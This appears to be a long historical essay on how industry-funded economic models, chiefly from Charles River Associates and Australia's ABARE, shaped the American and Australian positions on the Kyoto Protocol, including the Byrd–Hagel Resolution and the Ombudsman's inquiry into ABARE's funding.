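In 1996, CRA's economists, accompanied by API staff, presented their estimates to negotiators at the second COP in Geneva. They estimated that cutting emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2005 could cost developed countries 3.5 percent of GDP. An API manager said that people from several delegations had told him they "had no idea what the economic impact would be". If so, the industry was presenting its figures to some officials who had none of their own. Despite the presentation, the American delegation announced at the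 meeting that it would support binding limits.

In February the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) publicised the 1997 study in a press release, *Analysis Points to Economic Losses in Developing Countries* (1997), which opened by warning that many developing nations would suffer "significant economic harm". Montgomery had estimated that developing countries would lose on average a tenth as much as the OECD, with China losing 0.05 percent of GDP in 2030 and South Korea and India gaining slightly. The GCC included the average and told readers that the model was "not intended as a forecasting tool", but it did not tell them that API had sponsored the work.

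Mobil advertised the results in the *New York Times*, telling readers that limiting emissions could cost $200 to $580 per ton of carbon and that American GDP would drop by $105 billion in 2010 and $460 billion in 2030. The passages Franta quotes contain no warning about forecasting. He pointed out in Project Syndicate that Mobil, an API member, named neither the authors nor API. In a second advertisement, Mobil described work by CRA and Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates (WEFA) as "credible economic studies". API had funded WEFA's study too.

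Citing CRA, Chuck Hagel told the Senate that a cap at the 1990 level would "reduce economic growth by one percent a year" at first and by three percent later. CRA had estimated how much smaller the economy would be in a given year, not how much more slowly it would grow. If growth were one percentage point lower every year for 20 years, the economy would be about 18 percent smaller than without the cap. Hagel may have meant only that output would be one percent lower each year, but his listeners could not have known that. He called CRA a leading modelling firm and did not mention its client.

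CRA acknowledged API's sponsorship in the reports, and trade journalists usually mentioned it. IndustryWeek's *Study Questions Global-Warming Cost Estimates*, for example, described API as a major opponent of the Kyoto Protocol. But advertisements, letters to newspapers and speeches, which reached many more people, left out API's role.

Montgomery also became more categorical. In 1997 he told a House committee that CRA's estimate was a lower bound and that the uncertainties were "all on the upside". He reasoned that the model assumed an efficient carbon tax or trading system, while governments would probably choose clumsier policies. This was a fair point about policy, but technology could also improve faster than CRA assumed, which would lower the cost. Florentin Krause, who directed an energy research group, made this criticism the same year, saying that the studies the GCC cited left out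 the effect of an emissions cap on innovation.

### Bernstein's account

Paul Bernstein, who worked on the 1996, 1997 and 1998 studies, told Franta in a September 2017 interview that he still believed the group had "conducted sound economic analyses of the costs". But it bothered him that they had covered only costs, and that the industry had used the predicted job losses to argue for doing nothing. In his view, such models can be used to find which of several policies would reach the same climate goal most cheaply, but not to determine whether the goal is worth reaching.

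Bernstein also thought that API had known what results it would get. In a model that treats the economy as already at its best, any limit has a cost, so running CRA's models, he said, "would produce the results the API wanted". He thought it had also suited API that the models could not weigh costs against benefits. He said this a few months after he and Montgomery published another industry-commissioned study, which President Trump cited when announcing that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

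His account does not suggest that anyone altered the results for the client. Montgomery also seems to have thought carbon cuts were expensive before API hired him. At the Congressional Budget Office, he was responsible for a study that found even a $100 charge would not stop emissions from growing after 2000. API may simply have chosen an economist whose methods and opinions already suited it.

### Was CRA out of line with other forecasters?

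Bernstein told Franta that CRA's methods were similar to those of mainstream groups such as the climate policy programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that both took part in the Energy Modeling Forum. Franta answers that fossil-fuel companies also fund the MIT programme and the Forum.

A better test is to compare CRA's estimates with the government's own. *Limiting net greenhouse gas emissions in the United States*, a 1991 Energy Department study that Congress had requested, estimated that cutting emissions 20 percent by 2000 would require a tax of $500 per ton of carbon, two and a half times CRA's $200. This gives CRA only limited support, because Montgomery described his figure as the price of holding emissions steady, though Franta says it was for a 20 percent cut. The department was not neutral either. Its head, James Watkins, used the study to call such targets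 "clearly unwarranted", and the administration wanted to let emissions keep growing.

In 1998, the Energy Information Administration's *Comparing Cost Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol* provided a better comparison by putting six forecasts for the United States side by side. They came from CRA, WEFA, MIT, EPRI, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and the agency's own model. All six estimated what it would take to meet the American Kyoto target of 7 percent below 1990 levels entirely through domestic cuts. Prices are in 1996 dollars per metric ton of carbon.

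| Forecaster | Carbon price, 2010 | GDP loss, 2010 | Carbon price, 2020 | GDP loss, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | $295 | 2.1% | $316 | 2.4% |
| WEFA | $265 | 3.2% | $360 | 2.0% |
| Energy Information Administration | $348 | 4.2% | $305 | 0.8% |
| EPRI | $280 | 1.0% | $251 | about 1% |
| MIT | $266 | up to 1.5% | $147 | up to 1.5% |
| PNNL | $221 | not given | $286 | not given |

CRA's estimates for 2010 were not unusually high. The government's own Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast a higher price and twice the loss of GDP. It thought CRA's approach probably underestimated the costs, because CRA assumed that investors could foresee future prices perfectly and its model lacked the detail to capture all the disruption of a sudden rise in energy prices. The GDP losses forecast by the EIA and WEFA were larger mainly because they included the effect of temporary job losses.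 When the EIA removed these adjustment costs and compared only the unavoidable loss of output in 2010, the estimates it could calculate all fell between $60 billion and $94 billion.

In the forecasts for 2020, the two studies with API funding, CRA's and WEFA's, had the highest carbon prices and the largest GDP losses. Assumptions about technology account for much of the difference. MIT expected the economy to adopt low-carbon technology by 2020, so its carbon price fell to $147. The Energy Information Administration expected the target to increase the use of renewable energy in power generation by 115 percent, while WEFA expected only 11 percent. CRA's price kept rising because its economists expected rapid economic growth and thought technology would improve too slowly to keep up with demand. EPRI also had industry funding, from electric utilities, but its forecasts were among the lowest,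 so funding alone does not predict the result.

No one can compare these forecasts with what happened, because the United States never adopted the target. But CRA wrongly assumed that clean energy would keep costing four to six times as much as fossil fuel. That mistake affects the figures for 2030 much more than those for 2010, since new technology had little time to become cheap and spread before 2010.

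Some of the job figures that politicians attributed to CRA are harder to defend than its GDP forecasts. In 1998 Senator Mike Enzi cited CRA when he claimed that Kyoto would destroy 3.1 million jobs by 2010. The Energy Information Administration listed CRA among the forecasters whose models left out such job losses, so it is unclear how CRA could have produced that number. WEFA did model job losses and projected a total of 2.4 million, including 94,000 in Chicago and 68,000 in Phoenix.

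### The Clinton administration's low estimate

The White House's estimate did stand out in 1998. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, relied on runs of the PNNL model when she told Congress in March that Kyoto would be cheap. *Kyoto's costs* (Crow, 1998) reports that the administration put the cost at $7 billion to $10 billion in 2010 and the carbon price at $14 to $23 per ton. API hired CRA to find out how the administration had reached its estimate.

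Emissions trading explains most of the difference between CRA's carbon price and the administration's lowest one. The administration assumed that American companies could meet much of the target by buying emission credits abroad, where cuts were cheaper. The Energy Information Administration later calculated from the White House's report that the carbon price would be $192 with no trading, $54 with trading among developed countries, and $23 if key developing countries also joined. CRA's price without trading was $295, nearly 13 times the administration's lowest. Trading accounts for a factor of more than eight, and everything else, including the administration's forecast of slower economic growth, accounts for a factor of about 1.5.

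Montgomery had reached a similar conclusion before the report came out. He reconstructed the administration's undisclosed analysis and calculated that the price would be more than $170 if the United States could not buy credits. He argued that other governments opposed the unrestricted trading the White House was counting on, and that the treaty could cost more than $100 billion a year if they limited trading. Franta reports the $100 billion figure without this condition.

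Montgomery was right that the low estimate depended on concessions the administration had not yet won. In 2001, the European Union dropped its demand for a cap on trading, but only after the United States had rejected the Protocol.

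## Australia's industry-funded modelling and its Kyoto target, 1990–2007

Australia supported emission targets at the start of the 1990s. In October 1990 Bob Hawke's Labor government adopted the Toronto target, named after a 1988 climate conference. Under this target, emissions would stop growing by 2000 and fall 20 percent by 2005. According to Duncan's 1997 thesis, *Greenhouse economics*, Australia was one of only three countries that supported the target in 1992. By 1997 the country had a conservative government under John Howard. His foreign minister, Alexander Downer, said Australia could accept only a target that allowed "reasonable growth in our greenhouse emissions".

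In Duncan's account, a government agency's economic model overshadowed the IPCC's science in the years between. But Hawke's government had accepted the Toronto target only conditionally, saying in 1990 that it would not take measures that harmed the economy or Australian trade unless other major emitters acted too. Industry was already working on the cost argument. Drilled reports that the mining company CRA (later Rio Tinto, and unrelated to Charles River Associates) hired economists in 1989 to model a 20 percent cut. Ministers were therefore worried about costs before the agency had a model, and its figures probably strengthened that concern.

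### Who paid for the models

The agency was the Australian Bureau of Agricultural and Resource Economics (ABARE), created in 1988 within the government's department for primary industries and energy. Brian Fisher, an agricultural economist, ran it through the 1990s. Most of what is known about ABARE's funding comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Report of the investigation into ABARE's External Funding of Climate Change* (1998). The Ombudsman, Philippa Smith, investigated complaints about federal agencies and had access to the agency's files.

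In 1993 the government told ABARE to raise 30 percent of its budget from outside sources by 1995–96, and later raised the target to 40 percent. Money from other government agencies counted, so the target did not require private sponsors. But when ABARE began work on its climate model, MEGABARE, in March 1993, it sought industry funding early. It eventually planned to split the cost three ways between itself, other agencies and industry.

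Sponsors received seats on a steering committee. In November 1993, a consultant helping ABARE raise money through the Business Council of Australia, which represents the country's largest companies, asked how far "membership/influence" would depend on the size of a sponsor's contribution. For GIGABARE, the successor model, ABARE set a fee of A$50,000 a year for the two-year project. Nine companies and associations paid it in 1996–97, including Exxon, Mobil, Texaco, Statoil and BHP. The environment department paid as well.

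| | MEGABARE, whole project | GIGABARE, 1996–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | about A$650,000 | about A$1 million |
| All outside money | A$287,000 | A$500,000 |
| Industry money | A$160,000 | A$450,000 |
| Industry share of budget | about 25% | 45% |
| Industry share of outside money | 56% | 90% |

A higher figure came from Clive Hamilton, director of The Australia Institute, a think tank that opposed the government's climate policy. His briefing for negotiators at Bonn in August 1997, *Climate Change Policies in Australia* (Hamilton 1997), said that the fossil-fuel industry had provided "fully 80%" of the funding for ABARE's climate modelling in 1996–97. An appendix shows that he meant A$400,000 out of A$500,000 in outside contributions. This overstated industry's share of the whole cost, because ABARE paid the other half of the budget itself and A$400,000 was only about 40 percent of the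 total. Hamilton slightly understated industry's share of the sponsorship, however, because he listed two sponsors at A$25,000 each that the Ombudsman recorded at A$50,000.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 1997 the Australian Conservation Foundation (ACF), a national environmental group, applied for a seat on the GIGABARE committee and asked ABARE to waive the fee. Fisher replied that the group's expertise would be valuable but that he could not waive the fee. ABARE later said that a free seat would encourage "free rider behaviour" and that existing sponsors might use it as an excuse not to pay for the second year. The ACF complained to the Ombudsman in June.

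The environment department had already warned ABARE in November 1996 that groups such as the ACF could not afford the fee, and that critics were calling MEGABARE a "captive of industry". That month ABARE sent written invitations to companies and government agencies but to no environmental groups. ABARE said it had informally sounded out several of these groups and found too little interest, but Smith found almost no record of these approaches. She also rejected ABARE's argument that the environment department could represent the environmental side.

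Smith concluded that the committees existed mainly to raise money, which ABARE conceded, and that calling them steering committees was misleading. The fee kept out groups with little money, and the public could reasonably suspect that the research favoured industry.

Smith also criticised ABARE for acknowledging money from the foreign affairs department but not from industry in its main MEGABARE publication, the 1995 report *Global Climate Change*. ABARE replied that the sponsors had paid to develop the model, while the report was separate policy research. Smith rejected this distinction because a model's assumptions affect every result it later produces, and she called the acknowledgement misleading. ABARE had also named the economist Peter Dixon as an external referee of the report. Dixon said that his centre had only done a three-day editorial assessment, for A$3,000, and Smith found that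 the evidence mostly supported him. ABARE refused to retract its claim that he had refereed the report.

Smith thought other economists should judge the modelling and did not judge it herself. She said she did not question ABARE's integrity. She found that industry was involved early and closely in setting up the committee. Drilled goes further than that when it writes that she found fossil-fuel producers "involved at every stage" of the models' creation.

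Some evidence bears on whether the sponsors influenced the results. The minutes of the five MEGABARE committee meetings are brief and mostly technical, but ABARE acknowledged that it had sought the committee's views on policy content and simulation results. Alan Powell, the independent technical adviser to the GIGABARE committee, resigned in July 1997 because ABARE had not properly documented the model and was increasingly treating it as private property. He objected to a government justifying its policy with results from a "semi-secret, proprietary model". A month later, though, he told ABARE that the sponsors had probably not had an unreasonable influence on the published results. He had just resigned over the project, so he had little reason to protect ABARE.

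Hamilton later complained that the inquiry had "pulled every punch". But the Commonwealth Ombudsman said in her press release that ABARE had "compromised the credibility of this work" through its closed committees and poor disclosure.

### How MEGABARE produced its costs

MEGABARE was a general equilibrium model, like the one at Charles River Associates. ABARE's economists adapted it from GTAP, a trade model developed by an international collaboration. MEGABARE could divide the world into as many as 24 regions and 37 industries. In electricity and steel, it let producers switch only between known technologies. To simulate a treaty, the economists used a carbon tax to hold the developed countries to emission limits.

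In ABARE's modelling, Australia lost income in two ways. One was the cost of meeting its own target. ABARE expected Australian emissions to grow quickly, so a fixed target required a large cut, but it put the cost of each additional tonne of reduction at about the average for developed countries.

The other loss came from cuts abroad. If other developed countries burned less coal, Australia would export less of it at lower prices, and could afford fewer imports. Hamilton believed this loss was the larger one. He cited an experiment in ABARE's 1997 report, in which the economists assumed that Australian energy efficiency would improve 70 percent faster than in the standard run. This should have made the domestic target much easier to meet, yet the loss in 2020 fell only from 3.4 to 3.1 percent of gross national expenditure, the total that Australians spend. The experiment is not conclusive,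 because the economists also slowed other productivity growth to compensate.

If Hamilton was right, Australia's coal exporters would lose sales when the countries that bought their coal cut emissions, even if Australia itself was exempt from a target. A government that believed the model therefore had reason to want weak targets for those countries as well.

#### Small losses and large numbers

ABARE's 1995 results showed a fairly modest economic effect from stabilising emissions. Gross national expenditure per person would be 0.27 percent lower in 2000 than it would otherwise have been, and 0.49 percent lower in 2020. Hamilton calculated that Australian incomes would double in March 2025 instead of January 2025.

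His comparison was already out of date, because ABARE had published higher estimates in 1997. The 3.4 percent loss in that year's report would mean a delay of nearly a year and a half. That is still short compared with the 28 years incomes would take to double, but a government could reasonably care about it.

Ministers presented the losses very differently. In November 1996 the resources minister, Warwick Parer, a former coal executive, told the Senate that stabilising emissions would be equivalent to taking A$1,900 from every Australian's savings, or A$7,600 from a family of four. ABARE had calculated these figures by adding up the losses for every year to 2020, with future years discounted at 5 percent. Economists commonly add up discounted losses, but the total means little without the family's income over the same period. Hamilton put that income at about A$1.75 million, which makes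 the loss roughly 0.4 percent of it.

By 1997 Parer's figure had risen to A$9,000 per person. Hamilton attributed the increase mainly to a revision that limited how far electricity producers could switch to hydropower, and argued that nobody should trust a model in which such a small change could quadruple the cost. But the later figure was also for a tougher target, which may explain some of the increase. The earlier figure was for stabilising emissions by 2000, while the later one was for stabilising them by 2010 and then cutting them by 10 percent by 2020.

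Politicians also claimed that wages would fall by about 20 percent and that tens of thousands of people would lose their jobs. MEGABARE could not support both claims, because ABARE's economists calculated the 19 percent wage loss by holding employment fixed and letting wages fall until everyone who wanted work had it. If employers had cut jobs instead, wages would have fallen by less. Hamilton criticised ABARE for not correcting the ministers who quoted it.

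#### The technical dispute

Hamilton and the economist John Quiggin published a longer critique, *Economic Analysis of Greenhouse Policy*, in December 1997, during the Kyoto conference. A New South Wales agency that promoted renewable energy and efficiency sponsored the paper, so they also had a client with an interest in the subject. Hamilton and Quiggin (1997) argued that bias in how ABARE built, used and interpreted MEGABARE had exaggerated the cost of cutting emissions. In a press release from The Australia Institute, Quiggin advised the government to ignore the model altogether.

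Hamilton had already set out two of the main technical objections at Bonn. ABARE's economists, like those at Charles River Associates, assumed that nobody could save energy at no net cost and that a carbon tax would not lead anyone to invent or improve energy-saving technology. Both assumptions raise the estimated cost of meeting a target.

The first was awkward for a government that was relying on free savings at home. Its main domestic programme, the Greenhouse Challenge, consisted of voluntary agreements in which large companies promised measures that would pay for themselves. Australian studies had found that such measures could cut carbon dioxide emissions from energy by 20 to 48 percent. ABARE itself had estimated 30 percent in 1991. Montgomery's objection to engineering estimates applies here too, but it is hard to believe that the true potential was zero.

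As in the American studies, the second assumption matters most in long forecasts, and ABARE's ran to 2020. In a report it drafted for the environment department in the mid-1990s, ABARE suggested that renewables might supply about 10 percent of Australia's electricity by 2019. According to Drilled, they supplied 21 percent that year. The forecast may not have come from MEGABARE, but ABARE's economists seem to have underestimated how quickly clean energy could grow.

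In June 1997, 131 Australian economists signed a statement that the models the government relied on overestimated costs and underestimated benefits. Downer later replied that he could get a group of economists to sign almost anything. McKibbin (1998), who worked with another global model, G-Cubed, offered a more serious defence, arguing that such models, although abstract, were the best available input for economic policy. This is a good reason to use a model, but it does not justify either of the assumptions Hamilton criticised.

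ABARE also published its cost estimates without an estimate of climate damage to compare them with. The government and industry had both been willing to fund a model of what cutting emissions would cost. Fisher told Drilled that he had wanted a model that included damage, and that ABARE had built a prototype, but that neither the government nor industry would pay to finish it.

### ABARE's archives

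In 2026 Drilled reported on nearly 2,000 pages from ABARE's files, obtained from the National Archives. The pages show that oil companies were suggesting climate research to ABARE well before MEGABARE existed. In November 1988 a manager at BHP Petroleum proposed a study of the emissions from growing electricity demand. In March 1990 Shell Australia asked ABARE to consider how climate policies would affect coal and gas exports.

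Weeks after Shell's letter, Barry Jones, who ran ABARE's petroleum economics section, urged the agency to do more work on greenhouse issues. In 1991 he co-wrote a paper arguing that nobody could measure the costs of climate change with any certainty, and ABARE cited the paper for years. He later ran the oil and gas industry's main association and helped coordinate its campaign against Kyoto.

The early letters do not show the "complete, and willing, capture" of a government agency that the Australia Institute's research director, speaking to Drilled, saw in the documents. ABARE regularly asked the companies for research ideas, and it does not seem to have taken up BHP's straight away. Economists at an agency responsible for energy and mining would probably have thought of coal exports without Shell's help. Fisher said the climate modelling grew out of ABARE's research on international trade,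 which is plausible because the model was adapted from GTAP.

The files on commissioned research are more damaging. In 1995 the oil and gas association paid ABARE to study the industry's economic benefits. ABARE sent out drafts, and the association, BHP Petroleum and Esso responded with detailed changes. ABARE appears to have accepted many of them. One ABARE manager wrote that the challenge would be to give the association "something they can use without getting drawn into bad economics".

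In another case, the Meat Research Corporation commissioned a confidential study of farm emissions in 1992, after writing to one of the agencies involved that it did not do research to "shoot industry in the foot". ABARE later reworked its part of the study. In April 1994, when Paul Keating's Labor government was beginning to discuss a carbon tax, ABARE announced that cutting emissions from agriculture could cost farmers A$652 million. ABARE did not mention that the corporation had commissioned the original study.

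These projects show that ABARE let clients comment on its conclusions before publication and had previously failed to disclose a client, which makes its assurances about MEGABARE less convincing. Neither project was part of MEGABARE, though, so they do not show that sponsors changed MEGABARE's results.

### The case against uniform cuts

The European Union wanted every developed country to cut emissions by 15 percent by 2010. Australia instead asked for differentiated targets that would impose the same economic cost per person on each country. Under its proposal, a country would get an easier target if it had fast economic or population growth, high emissions per unit of output, large exports of fossil fuels, or exports that took a lot of fossil fuel to produce, all of which applied to Australia.

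Australian ministers took their evidence from ABARE, which estimated that uniform cuts would cost each Australian 22 times as much as each European. A ratio like this can sound alarming even when both costs are small, because it rises sharply as the European cost approaches zero.

There was a case for equal costs, since governments are more likely to join a treaty that does not hurt them much more than their neighbours. But Hamilton pointed out that the more coal other countries gave up, the more export income Australia would lose, and the easier its own target would have to become. So the country that stood to lose the most from a global move away from coal would have had the least reason to make that move itself.

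ABARE also warned that energy-intensive industry would move to countries without targets, a shift economists call carbon leakage. It estimated that for every million tonnes of emissions developed countries cut, other countries would emit an extra 139,000 tonnes. Even on this estimate, 86 percent of the reduction would remain. Hamilton expected much less leakage, partly because only about 15 percent of Australia's emissions came from industries that might move.

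Fisher promoted the results abroad. In 1996 he spoke alongside David Montgomery of Charles River Associates at an oil industry symposium in Paris, where he argued that emissions cuts in rich countries could hurt poor ones. Fisher, who headed the agency that sold seats to Exxon and Mobil, was also a member of Australia's treaty negotiating team from 1996 to 2001.

The Australian government also let business groups join its official delegations, together with conservation groups, according to a 1993 Business Council newsletter quoted by Drilled. The government had asked the council to help pay for this. The council called it a rare opportunity, but said that Canada and the United States had recently begun to do the same. Hamilton (2006), in *The Dirty Politics of Climate Change*, claimed that Australia was the only developed country to put fossil-fuel lobbyists on its delegation. The newsletter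 casts doubt on this, at least for the early 1990s. It is also unclear what the lobbyists' presence changed.

Fisher has responded to his critics by saying that ABARE helped save the Kyoto talks. He told Drilled that uniform targets were stupid because they ignored differences between economies, and that the negotiations would have failed without differentiated ones. He may be right that too many countries found a uniform cut unacceptable. The final targets ranged from 8 percent below 1990 levels for the European Union to 10 percent above for Iceland.

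But differentiation had other supporters, and they did not need ABARE's model. Norway wanted rich or high-emitting countries to do more, which would have given Australia a tougher target than most. The European Union was already planning to divide its target unequally among its members, with easier terms for poorer ones such as Portugal and Greece. ABARE's particular contribution was to argue that countries dependent on fossil fuels should get easier targets. Fisher has not shown that the talks needed that argument, and he is judging his own work. His reply also does not address what the archives show about ABARE's clients.

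### 108 percent and the land-clearing clause

The Kyoto Protocol allowed Australia's average emissions in 2008–2012 to reach 108 percent of their 1990 level. Most developed countries had to make cuts, and only Iceland received a larger increase.

Australia probably won its Kyoto target through its bargaining position rather than by persuading other governments that the modelling was right. Hamilton reported that foreign officials were almost uniformly sceptical of the modelling, and the American official Tim Wirth criticised it publicly in July 1997. But Howard had said that Australia should never have signed the UNFCCC, members of his government were hinting that it might withdraw, and the conference made decisions by consensus. In Putnam's terms, ABARE's figures may have been most useful for convincing other governments that Australia's win-set really was small, even if they did not believe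 the figures.

Australia obtained a second concession in Article 3.7 of the Protocol, which let a developed country include emissions from land-use change in its 1990 baseline if its land use and forests had been a net source of emissions that year. Australia was one of the few developed countries that met this condition, because its farmers had been clearing large areas of forest and bush, which releases carbon as the vegetation burns or rots. Clearing had fallen considerably by 1997, so Australia could count a reduction that had already happened towards its target.

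A calculation by The Australia Institute shows how much this was worth. If Australia stopped clearing land altogether, its other emissions, including all those from fossil fuels, could rise to 133 percent of their 1990 level without exceeding the target. This implies that clearing had produced about 19 of every 100 tonnes in 1990, and everything else 81. The target allowed 108 tonnes, which is a third more than 81. (Hamilton had earlier put the share from clearing at about a quarter, but officials were still revising the data.)

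ABARE itself estimated that ending land clearing would cost less than A$2 per tonne of carbon dioxide in lost farm output. If Australia had ended clearing and kept its other emissions at 1990 levels, it would have cut its total by 19 percent, more than the European Union was asking for. Its other emissions were growing, so it would still have had to act on fossil fuels. But ABARE's 1995 study covered only carbon dioxide from energy, so the most quoted estimates of what a target would cost Australia left out one of the cheapest ways to meet it.

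### Refusal and ratification

Australia signed the Protocol in April 1998 but did not ratify it. In June 2002 Howard told parliament that ratifying would cost jobs and damage industry while the United States stayed out and developing countries had no targets. Australia's terms were unusually generous, so the target for 2008–2012 can hardly have been the main problem, though his government may have feared stricter targets afterwards.

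Hamilton attributes much of the refusal to the Australian Industry Greenhouse Network, an alliance of industry associations and companies. After Kyoto, John Eyles, a senior manager at the aluminium company Alcoa, took leave from his job to run it. According to Hamilton, Eyles made it a powerful lobby for mining and aluminium and used it to turn the government's lukewarm support for the Protocol into outright rejection. Meg McDonald, a senior Australian negotiator at Kyoto, went to work for Alcoa and represented it in the network.

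The most detailed evidence about the network comes from Guy Pearse, a member of Howard's Liberal Party who had advised the environment minister, Robert Hill. For his doctoral thesis, *The business response to climate change*, finished in 2005, Pearse interviewed 56 people, including cabinet ministers, departmental heads, lobbyists and environmentalists. Hamilton publicised some of the interviews the following year. In them, a group of lobbyists for coal, oil, mining, aluminium, cement and electricity called themselves the "greenhouse mafia". Almost all had been senior public servants who worked on energy or industry policy.

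These lobbyists said that officials in their old departments had called them in to check and help write cabinet submissions and briefings for ministers. When Hill proposed a climate measure, they heard about it early and warned the ministers who would oppose it. One said that "we reverse-managed that ministerial (greenhouse) committee so many times".

Lobbyists have a professional interest in sounding powerful, and Hamilton, who chose the quotations, was a committed opponent. But unauthorised disclosure of cabinet documents was a crime, so these were risky boasts. Pearse also had connections on the government's side. The lobbyists therefore probably had the access they described. It is harder to say whether that access changed the decision on Kyoto, and Pearse designed his study to explain how business groups behaved, not why the government chose its policies.

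The timing suggests that the American rejection of the Protocol was another cause. Howard refused to ratify more than a year after President Bush had rejected it, and he gave the American absence as one of his reasons. The network had opposed the treaty since well before then. It may have helped prevent ratification while the United States might still have joined, but the American decision gave Howard a much easier argument.

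Businesses also felt pressure from the government. Insurers, tourism companies and gas producers stood to gain from cutting emissions but mostly kept quiet. One senior businessman told Hamilton that his company would not call for ratification because ministers made decisions every week that affected its profits, and it did not want them to start favouring its competitors. The companies that ministers heard from therefore poorly represented what business as a whole wanted.

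According to leaked notes taken by a Rio Tinto executive, Howard himself sought help from the heads of several large mining and energy companies at a meeting in May 2004. He told them that he was in political trouble because the Labor leader, Mark Latham, had promised to ratify Kyoto and support renewable energy. He wanted ideas for a policy that would look credible without extending the national renewable energy target. The industry minister asked everyone to keep the meeting secret because there would be "a huge outcry" if renewable energy companies found out. By this time the government and the companies wanted much the same thing, which makes it hard to tell who was influencing whom.

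Latham lost the election that year, but Labor won in November 2007 under Kevin Rudd, who had made the same promise. He signed the instrument of ratification on 3 December, the day his government took office. An Australian government can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament, so once the industry lost the cabinet's support, it had no way to block ratification in the legislature, as 34 senators can in the United States. Rudd accepted the same target and land-clearing clause that Howard had refused, and Australia met the target.

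## The United States from the Byrd–Hagel Resolution to the rejection of Kyoto, 1997–2002

In July 1996, Under Secretary of State Tim Wirth announced that the Clinton administration would seek "legally binding" emissions targets for developed countries, a commitment that 34 senators could block. The secretary of state repeated this position to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January 1997. The Berlin Mandate still exempted developing countries.

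The GCC tried to change the administration's position. Its representatives met administration officials, members of Congress and President Clinton at least ten times in 1996 and 1997, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *U.S. Policymakers Want Input*. In at least two meetings with the State Department, they argued that there was no need to rush into controls, but the administration kept its position.

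The GCC did better in the Senate. William O'Keefe, who ran the coalition by then, said it met members of Congress every week. Brulle reports that it also worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel to gather support for a resolution on what the Senate would accept. Byrd was a Democrat from West Virginia, a coal state, and Hagel a Republican from Nebraska.

### The two conditions

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, advised the United States not to sign any climate agreement, at Kyoto or afterwards, that would cause "serious harm" to the American economy, or that required developed countries to limit their emissions without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The Senate also wanted any treaty to come with a detailed analysis of its costs and of the laws needed to carry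 it out.

The resolution was only an opinion, which needed a simple majority and did not bind the president. But it had 65 sponsors, 45 Republicans and 20 Democrats, and that number mattered more than the resolution's legal force. Even if all 35 other senators voted for a treaty, its supporters would have to win over 32 of the sponsors to reach the 67 votes needed to approve it.

The administration also had no completed economic analysis to address the second condition. It had promised one for more than a year, but about a week before the vote Janet Yellen told Congress that the attempt had failed. Senators who wanted a figure that July therefore had to rely mostly on industry estimates, and Hagel cited Charles River Associates.

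### What the 95–0 vote measured

The Senate passed the resolution on 25 July 1997 by 95 votes to none, with five senators absent. The Kyoto Protocol did not exist yet, and the debate in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows that senators voted yes for incompatible reasons. Even so, President Bush later cited the vote as proof of a "clear consensus" against the Protocol.

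Some senators wanted no treaty at all. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would oppose ratification whatever happened, because he did not accept the science. Hagel called the need for a treaty "questionable" and said that scientists had not come close to establishing that there was a problem.

Unlike his co-sponsor, Chuck Hagel, Byrd believed that human activity was probably warming the planet and that there was enough evidence to act immediately. "I am not out to kill the treaty," he told the Senate. But if the administration brought back one that exempted developing countries, he added, "count me in on the assassination of the treaty".

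Several senators who wanted binding limits also voted yes, among them John Kerry, Joseph Lieberman, John Chafee, Max Baucus and Patty Murray. Kerry said the resolution was about negotiating tactics and complained that some of its sponsors wanted nothing to happen. Murray thought it would strengthen the American position. According to Baucus, even Wirth had told a Senate committee that the text was "largely on the button".

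These senators first made sure that the wording was acceptable to them. In prepared exchanges on the Senate floor, Byrd assured Chafee and Jeff Bingaman that developing countries would not have to accept the same targets as rich ones and could start with modest steps, as long as those steps were binding and began in the same period. Jon Kyl of Arizona saw this as a weakness, because a country could meet the timetable with a target so lax that it changed nothing.

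The two sponsors also disagreed about emissions trading: Byrd was willing to consider it to lower costs for American companies, while Hagel opposed it in any form. The vote therefore did not settle what sort of treaty could have passed. A Protocol in which China promised to slow the growth of its emissions might have satisfied Byrd, though it would not have won over Inhofe. Kyoto did allow some growth elsewhere, giving Australia a target above its 1990 level.

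Still, the treaty's supporters could not treat the vote as harmless, because 95 senators had voted for a text that rejected the exemption the administration had accepted at Berlin. Near the end of the debate, Kerry said that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd immediately contradicted him, saying that a promise by developing countries to negotiate later was "simply unacceptable", and Kerry corrected himself.

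#### Coal, unions and farmers

The GCC's influence on the vote is hard to separate from pressures that senators already faced at home. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky said that 25,000 jobs in his state depended directly on coal, and his Democratic colleague Wendell Ford predicted that factories as well as mines would close. Mike Enzi represented Wyoming, which produced more coal than any other state. Senators from these states would probably have objected to the treaty even without lobbying.

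Trade unions gave Democrats a further reason to object. Hagel said that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had testified at his hearings alongside manufacturers and farmers, and that all of them expected the treaty to do great damage. In an article that Hagel had reprinted in the record, the Republican politician Jack Kemp wrote that the federation's executive council thought an agreement could not work unless developing countries accepted the same commitments. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, a Democrat, said that jobs were her only reason for supporting the resolution, and compared the treaty to the trade agreement with Mexico. These accounts of the unions' position come from politicians whose case it supported, but nobody in the debate disputed them.

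In November 1996, 18 farm groups, including the American Farm Bureau Federation, wrote to Clinton asking him to withdraw his support for binding limits. They feared restrictions on diesel, fertiliser and livestock, and complained that the administration had not consulted them.

The GCC supplied some of the arguments. Senator Chafee, who wanted a treaty, cited its testimony when he warned that the European Union planned to share out its target among its members. Under the plan Kerry described, Portugal could increase its emissions by 40 percent while Belgium cut them by 10 percent. American companies would have no similar arrangement with other countries unless the treaty allowed emissions trading.

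Brulle's conclusion that the GCC's lobbying contributed to the resolution's passage seems right. O'Keefe's account of weekly meetings shows access and effort, but he had a strong incentive to advertise both. The GCC could hardly have produced a unanimous vote on its own, and the unions' opposition probably made its work with Democrats much easier.

### "It's not global and it won't work"

In September 1997 the GCC and several trade associations set up the Global Climate Information Project to campaign against the treaty before the Kyoto conference. They spent $13 million on the campaign, which the firm Goddard Claussen/First Tuesday produced. The advertisements warned of higher petrol prices and economic damage, under the slogan "It's not global and it won't work".

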